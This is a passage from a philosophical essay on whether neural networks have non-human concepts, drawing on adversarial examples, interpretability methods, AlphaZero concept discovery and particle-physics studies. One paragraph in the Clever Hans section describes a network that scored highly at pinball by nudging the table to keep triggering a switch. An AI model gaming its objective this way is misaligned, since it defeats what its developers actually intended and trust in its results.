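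According to Boge, a network's units become correlated with certain pixel patterns during training. In some pictures the correlation is weak, and a change that people hardly notice can destroy it. He compares the network to an imaginary version of Alex the parrot that has seen only perfect circles. This parrot recognizes a yellow ellipse as round, but fails when the ellipse becomes slightly longer and darker. Boge would conclude that the parrot had only grouped some stimuli together and had no concept of roundness.

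That conclusion would be reasonable if the imaginary parrot had done nothing else. But the real Alex earned his reputation by comparing and combining properties, and an attack on a classifier doesn't test either ability. GoogLeNet could not take Pepperberg's test because it can only choose from a list of labels. Its failures are good evidence that it groups pictures on a different and more fragile basis than people do. The case against it having concepts depends more on how little it can do with the labels it produces.

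People in Zhou and Firestone's experiments guessed a machine's strange labels better than chance. Boge anticipates the objection that if people can see why a network answered as it did, its categories may not be so foreign. He replies that the experiments used a selected subset of adversarial examples, on which networks and people still partly agree, and that this subset can't represent all the ways a network can go wrong. Dujmović and colleagues' results support him, because agreement fell to about chance when the alternative labels also fitted the image.

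This reply defends his view but does not prove it. Blind spots are also a selected subset, because researchers found them by looking for weaknesses. Even if people's guesses were always right, they would not settle the matter, since someone can guess that burning toast will set off a smoke alarm without learning whether the alarm has a concept of fire.

### Telling the readings apart

More informative experiments would examine what the part of the network does besides producing "gibbon". The table shows what they might find under three of the descriptions. Repeated mixed results from careful experiments would support the remaining description, that the content is indeterminate.

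| Test | It represents gibbons | It represents a fine pattern | It is not a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pattern from gibbon photographs | The part usually stays active | The part goes quiet | Either result is possible |
| Use the part in a new task | It helps with tasks about gibbons, such as grouping apes | It helps with tasks about the pattern, even without animals | It helps with little except the original labels |
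| Activate the part artificially | Later steps proceed as if a gibbon were present | Later steps proceed as if the pattern were present | Only the score for "gibbon" changes |

Researchers could use the part in a new task by holding it fixed and training only a simple classifier on top of it. If they retrained the whole network, any success might come from something it learned during the retraining. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Boge cites, sets a stricter standard. He thinks a system with concepts should be able to apply old knowledge to a new kind of case and also adapt its way of solving a problem to that case.

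To activate part of a network artificially, researchers must know which part to activate. Williams and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders yield coarser or finer features depending on their settings. One setting might give a single feature for apes, and another might give several, including one for gibbons. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network, and suggest judging a division by how well it helps people predict and control what the network does. A claim about content should therefore hold under more than one reasonable division.

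The experiments also need to combine correlation and intervention in the same network. Boge's evidence from physics doesn't quite do this. The SciNet researchers showed that two units in their network tracked physical quantities. In a different study, Chang and colleagues removed information about a particle's mass from the data, and their network's performance fell, in one case to the level of guessing. This shows that the second network relied on the information, but it doesn't show which part of the network carried it. Boge supposes that switching off the right units would have had the same effect.

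Kim and colleagues developed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets researchers look for a concept without knowing in advance which units carry it. Researchers collect pictures that fit the concept and pictures that don't, run both sets through the network, and record the activity in one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction that best separates the two sets. Suppose a layer has two units, and striped things produce activity of about (3, 1) while other things produce about (1, 1). The direction for "striped" is then (1, 0). If the network computes its score for "zebra" as 2 times the first unit plus 0.5 times the second, moving 0.1 in this direction raises the score by 0.2, so stripes count in favor of "zebra".

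Kim and colleagues used this method to find that one classifier relied on the color red to recognize fire engines and another associated aprons with women. They also found that adversarial examples produce a different distribution of results from ordinary pictures. The method could show whether the activity for "black-and-white fur" survives in a late layer when the network processes the altered panda. If it does, that would suggest that the network still detects the fur but gives it too little weight.

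The examples determine what the direction represents, but perhaps not precisely. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may be the direction for "orange" instead. Räz traces this to the general difficulty that a set of examples includes only part of what a concept applies to, which leaves the meaning open. Even a perfectly outlined airplane could stand for "airplane" or for "tube with wings". He recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network and giving more credence to concepts they all find.

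Freiesleben also notes that TCAV can't discover which non-human concepts a network uses, because someone would first have to provide examples of them. A computer could provide some, for instance by perturbing a thousand pictures toward "gibbon" and adding random noise of the same size to another thousand. TCAV would then find a direction for whatever the first thousand have in common. Researchers could test that direction's influence on other labels, but they still wouldn't know what the pictures had in common.

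Harding has turned theories of content into tests for language models. Her criteria require that a pattern of activity carry information about a property, that the model use this information in its task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. As Williams and colleagues report, she argues that iterative null space projection, a popular method of intervention, fails to separate the content researchers have in mind from other content that occurs with it. The method repeatedly removes from a model's activity every direction that a simple classifier could use to detect the property. If it removed "gibbon" from GoogLeNet, it might well also remove a fine pattern common in gibbon photographs, and the drop in performance would be consistent with the model having used either one.

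Harding's criteria could rule out a part of GoogLeNet that is active for gibbons but has no effect on the label. They would be less useful for deciding whether a part represents gibbons or a pattern that nearly always accompanies them, since a classifier with only one task uses both in the same way. More tasks would help, because some would require the network to treat gibbons and the pattern differently.

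### Models that do more than label

Boge limited his conclusions to the networks of his time. He expected that systems with several kinds of input, such as Google's planned successors to its language model PaLM, could make it much more defensible to speak of concepts. Many models in use in 2026 accept both pictures and text, so a researcher can ask one whether two unfamiliar objects have the same color or shape, which is the kind of question Alex answered. Doubts about GoogLeNet that rest on its fixed list of labels do not apply to such models, but researchers still need experiments to find out how well any particular model combines what it represents.

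The disjunction problem does carry over to language models, and their training objective helps less in solving it. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. The dialogue on misrepresentation observes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting its text very well. People can call the sentence false, but it isn't an error by the standard of prediction. Developers usually train a model further to give answers that people or automatic checks judge to be good, and a teleological theory could use this later stage to argue that the model has a function closer to telling the truth.

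A language model's feature can also be active when the thing it represents is absent, so this activity is a poor sign of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who thinks of a dog because another person asked what kind of animal is named Fido. The listener has made no mistake, even if no dog is there. Similarly, a model's feature for gibbons may become active because a question mentions a zoo. Researchers therefore have to distinguish representing a gibbon from judging that a picture shows one.

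Research on belief in language models has run into the same difficulties. Williams and colleagues recount that early studies trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true, and called the result the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers did not generalize well, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built better sets of sentences and altered the activity to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly. Levinstein and Herrmann now propose four criteria for belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

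Some researchers take the resemblance between large models as a sign that they share content. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models' internal states become more alike as the models improve, because they all approach the structure of the same reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs two models treat as similar. Landau and Keren reply that this comparison can't show what any state is about, since two models could treat the same pictures as similar while both track a fine pattern. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental resemblance. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, much of the similarity disappeared, though some local similarities remained.

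Perturbed pictures still fool these models. Grok 4.2, for example, usually labeled the eight perturbed historical photographs fake. But when a model can answer questions, an experimenter can investigate its error. A reader's comment on the dialogue suggests judging whether someone has mistaken a cow for a horse by what they expect to see when they point a flashlight at it. Similarly, an experimenter could perturb a picture of a panda until the model called it a gibbon, then ask how long the animal's arms are, what color its fur is and what it would do in a tree. If the model described a long-armed ape about to swing from a branch, it would be hard to deny that it had applied a concept of a gibbon to the wrong animal. If it described a heavy black-and-white animal with round ears, the perturbation would have changed the name the model gave the animal but left most of its description accurate.

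## Concepts that people lack and might learn

Chess is a better place than photographs to look for non-human concepts, because both players can see every piece. If a program chooses a move that no grandmaster would consider, the reason can't be a signal too faint for people to perceive, but it may not be an unfamiliar concept either. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. They looked for the last two in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows promising moves several turns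 ahead.

### A bishop that takes a detour

In one position from the study, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, following the usual principles. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The only difference from the grandmaster's position is the black pawn on h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved there.

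Strong players already provoke weaknesses and occasionally sacrifice queens, so they know all the elements of this plan. According to Schut and colleagues, only the combination of these ideas in such positions is new. The key move in a second puzzle for the same concept is a pawn advance that the grandmaster called "not natural". The researchers concede that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common, or why AlphaZero's handling of them should count as one concept.

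### Finding a direction inside AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the activity of one layer. To find such a direction, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with inferior lines that its search considered and rejected. If z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a rejected one, they look for a list of weights v that solves

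minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small leaves most of the weights at zero, so the direction depends on few units. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition, so a usable search has to exclude that case. Suppose a layer has three units, with activity (3, 1, 4) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 5) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) uses only the first unit and gives the preferred line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1. Since many directions could separate one pair, the researchers add rejected lines that branch off at different points. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

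To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In layer 19, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions themselves varied in nearly the same number of directions (728 and 730), so the researchers took the gap as a sign that these layers might contain concepts absent from human games.

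The method produces many directions, and most are useless or familiar. The first filter tests whether another learner can benefit from a direction. Schut and colleagues collected positions that exemplify the direction. As the student, they chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. It learned faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and after 50 passes it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

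The second filter selects for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from the main patterns of activity in grandmasters' games, then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it better, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%. At these rates, the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

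The novelty filter measures what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent in a timed game.

### Four champions and thirteen concepts

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied the lines AlphaZero chose in those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

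| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. For the concept behind the bishop's detour, it rose from none of four puzzles to two of four. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because whole-number changes with this split and average can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would include at least eight rises about one time in 18.

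It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned in this study, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept. They acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players at this level do so anyway. The experiment with student networks controlled for this by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Giving other grandmasters the same random positions would help to show whether players learned a particular concept or just looked for counterintuitive moves more often. Because each player received different concepts, a failure could reflect the concept, the player or the difficulty of the new puzzles.

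*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal activity and human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. It reports that the network's early layers encode human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift toward "alien representations", but the drop shows only that the test recovers less of the human concepts. The deeper layers might have discarded information that the network no longer needs, or they might hold it in a form that the test misses.

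### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on something that won't work elsewhere. Boge cites a network that got superhuman scores at a pinball video game. It moved the ball to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball kept triggering the switch. A real machine would probably have registered a tilt and ended the game.

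Boge worries about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network might succeed because it has learned a feature that holds across a vast body of data and is useful for prediction, but for which no person has a concept. Scientists could then predict a phenomenon without understanding why the predictions work, and would lack the ideas they need to build their own theories. Boge thinks this would be worse if networks have only proxies for concepts, which function like concepts in some tasks but not in others. We could perhaps learn real concepts from a system that had them, but the explanations from a system with only proxies might be nonsense even when its predictions were excellent.

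He supports the worry with studies from particle physics. Physicists distinguish the quantities they reconstruct fairly directly from a detector, such as a particle's momentum, from "higher-level" ones that they calculate by combining several of these. An important higher-level quantity is invariant mass. When an unstable particle decays into two others with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, its mass m follows from

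m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

in units where the speed of light is 1. In a 2014 study by Baldi and colleagues that Boge describes, a deep network had to recognize simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical heavy particle. Giving it the higher-level quantities in addition to the basic ones improved its performance only modestly, and giving it the higher-level ones alone made it worse. Simpler methods benefited much more from the physicists' quantities. The deep network had apparently extracted most of that information by itself.

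In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) tested what a network had learned by removing differences in mass from the data. Their networks had to tell electron–positron pairs that came from a hypothetical heavy particle from pairs that came from a photon. A deep network given the energies and momenta achieved an AUC of 0.989. The researchers then weighted each collision in inverse proportion to how common its mass was among collisions from the same source. Suppose that 900 of the heavy particle's collisions fall in a high-mass group and 100 in a low-mass group, while the photon's split 200 to 800. Weights of 1/900, 1/100, 1/200 and 1/800 give each group a total weight of 1, so mass no longer separates the two sources. They call this planing, after the carpenter's tool. A deep network trained on the planed data had an AUC of 0.494, no better than guessing.

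For a second version of the heavy particle, a simple network still reached 0.627 after Chang and colleagues removed mass. They traced most of the remaining performance to a difference in the directions of the electron and the positron relative to the beam. When they removed that difference as well, even a deep network reached only 0.532.

The researchers trained new networks on the altered data, although Boge writes as if they had removed the information from a network that was already trained. The experiment therefore shows that the data contained almost nothing else to learn from, which is strong evidence about the task but weaker evidence about what the first network represented. Chang and colleagues make a similar point with a toy example of a network that separates points inside a circle from points outside it. Its boundary is roughly circular, but the network has no way to identify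 that boundary as a circle.

Mass is also a concept that physicists already have, and they could remove it by planing the data only because they knew which quantity to weight by. So none of these studies is an instance of the Actually Smart Hans problem, but they make it plausible by showing that networks can learn informative quantities unaided. A real instance would look like a network that kept performing well after researchers had removed every informative quantity they could name, but they would still have to rule out that the network was exploiting an artifact of the simulation.

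### An overlooked property of jets

Physicists have come closer to a real instance with jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. A convolutional network was slightly better than six standard quantities at telling jets from W bosons apart from jets from lighter quarks and gluons. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, tried to find out what the network was using.

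They compared classifiers by taking pairs of jets, one of each kind, and counting how often two classifiers put a pair in the same order. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, since two classifiers that each order 80% of pairs correctly could disagree about 40% of them. The search then went as follows:

1. Build a classifier from the quantities physicists already use.
2. Collect the pairs that it and the network order differently.
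3. Search a large family of formulas for the one that best matches the network on those pairs.
4. Add that formula to the classifier and repeat.

A seventh quantity closed the gap. It belongs to a class that jet researchers had overlooked, and Faucett and colleagues could interpret it physically. If the network was using this quantity, it was using something specialists had neglected but could understand once they saw it.

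The search could find only formulas from a family that people had defined in advance, and Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate the choice of family. Even when a formula matches the network's decisions, the network may compute a different quantity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that reproduce a network's outputs from explanations whose intermediate steps also match its internal activity. The seventh quantity passed a test of how well it reproduced the network's outputs, which is enough to give physicists a useful new idea whether or not the network computes that quantity.

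### New words for machine concepts

If a network has a concept that people lack, people will need a way to talk about it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words, mainly because familiar ones mislead. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity matched the sentiment of a text and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat", so people could use a machine concept in ordinary sentences before they fully understood it.

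Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They trained only the lists for the new words and left the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words gave the model human concepts, the length of an answer and the diversity of a set of answers. A third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer. Only the third word conveys a concept from the model to people, and that concept is the model's version of a familiar idea.

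One objection is that existing language is sufficient, because a long enough description can convey anything. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions make communication slow, and that nobody would want to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to coin words, but it implies that people might grasp a machine concept without a new word for it. The Dutch word "gezelligheid", one of their examples, has no exact English equivalent, yet English speakers can learn from a sentence or two that it means a cozy, sociable warmth. The lack of a word is therefore weak evidence that people lack the concept.

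*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models could teach people such concepts. In its hypothetical example, a chess model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. The model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's present ability and answers questions, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not ask. The paper acknowledges that such lessons depend on a cooperative model and would be hard to evaluate, especially if the knowledge were superhuman. A student might feel enlightened by a fluent tutor without getting better at the puzzles, so a test on unseen positions would still be necessary.

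### Used, named, or both

A concept stops being non-human once somebody learns it, so the best proof that a network had a non-human concept destroys the example.

This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a researcher can establish that people lacked a concept in January and had it in June, just as a teacher can establish that a pupil has learned a word. But showing that people lacked the concept at first requires its own evidence, and the grandmasters' initial puzzles provide only a little. A player who fails four puzzles may have the concept and miscalculate. Even if all four players lacked it, somebody else might have it.

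It is also hard to establish that people have learned a machine concept, because Freiesleben counts a concept as human only if somebody both uses it and can communicate about it effectively. A grandmaster who solves two new puzzles out of four may be using AlphaZero's concept or a rougher idea that happens to give the same moves. If she can't say what the puzzles have in common, she meets at most the first condition. People could also use a new word such as "super_chess_37" to talk about a concept long before anyone could apply it in play. People are therefore likely to learn a machine concept gradually, and for a time the concept may be neither clearly human nor clearly non-human.

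### Concepts that nobody could learn

Concepts that nobody has yet may differ widely in how hard they are to learn. Physicists could use the new quantity for jets as soon as someone wrote it down. If the chess results hold up, some of the world's best players need hours of study to partly learn the chess concepts. Other concepts might be impossible for people to learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that when a network generalizes well, people can understand the algorithms by which it does so. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. An alien concept, meaning one that nobody could ever translate for people, would be a counterexample. They argue that without the principle, trying to explain networks by their internal mechanisms is hopeless. That gives researchers a reason to work as if the principle were true, but it isn't evidence for it.

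Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, which gives some reason to think people could learn the concepts they lack. A category with no pattern, such as an arbitrary selection from a million chess positions, has no description much shorter than a list of a million yeses and noes. People could understand it only as a list, and no network could extend it correctly to new positions. A feature that generalizes must therefore have a shorter description. But that description may still be a formula with 50,000 terms, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that compressing a file always makes it easier to understand.

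That people have not learned a concept is poor evidence that they cannot learn it. Ophthalmologists learned something about retinas from fifteen minutes of instruction that they had not learned in years of practice. Understanding can also take much longer, as in Boge's example of Rydberg's formula for the spacing of spectral lines. The formula described a regularity that nobody could explain, and it later helped lead Niels Bohr to his model of the atom, which used concepts Rydberg did not have.

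To make a convincing case that people cannot learn a feature, researchers would need to explain the failure as well as demonstrate it. For example, they might show that the feature depends on thousands of interacting conditions, and that every version simple enough to learn loses most of its predictive value. They would have to let people use instruments and calculators, because a physicist who can't work out an invariant mass in her head still has the concept. They would also have to try new vocabulary, because a description that is far too long in existing terms may be short in new ones. The term "invariant mass", for instance, replaces a formula. Such evidence could make it likely that people as they are now will never grasp the feature, but it probably could not rule out every future method of teaching.

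### Static and strategy

Both 2025 position papers count adversarial examples as evidence on this question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the panda paper and the retraining experiments to support the claim that networks rely on "concepts that are not obvious to humans". Hewitt and colleagues expect adversarial examples to persist and mention people's inability to reason about them as a reason to think human and machine concepts will not converge.

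Unlike the altered panda example, the chess study starts from a system's successes, identifies a direction in a particular layer, and tests whether examples chosen using that direction help a learner with new cases.

The retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues narrow the difference. Their second network learned from perturbed pictures and applied what it learned to ordinary ones, much as AlphaZero's student learned from selected positions and applied the lesson to others. By that standard, non-robust features are teachable too, at least to a network. The experiments did not test whether people can learn them. To find out, researchers could enlarge the perturbations until people can see them, teach volunteers with examples that push pictures toward "gibbon" or some other label, and then test the volunteers on new examples. Volunteers who learned to sort the patterns could then describe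 what they were looking for. If they failed, the patterns might be too intricate to learn in an afternoon, or there might be no concept to teach.
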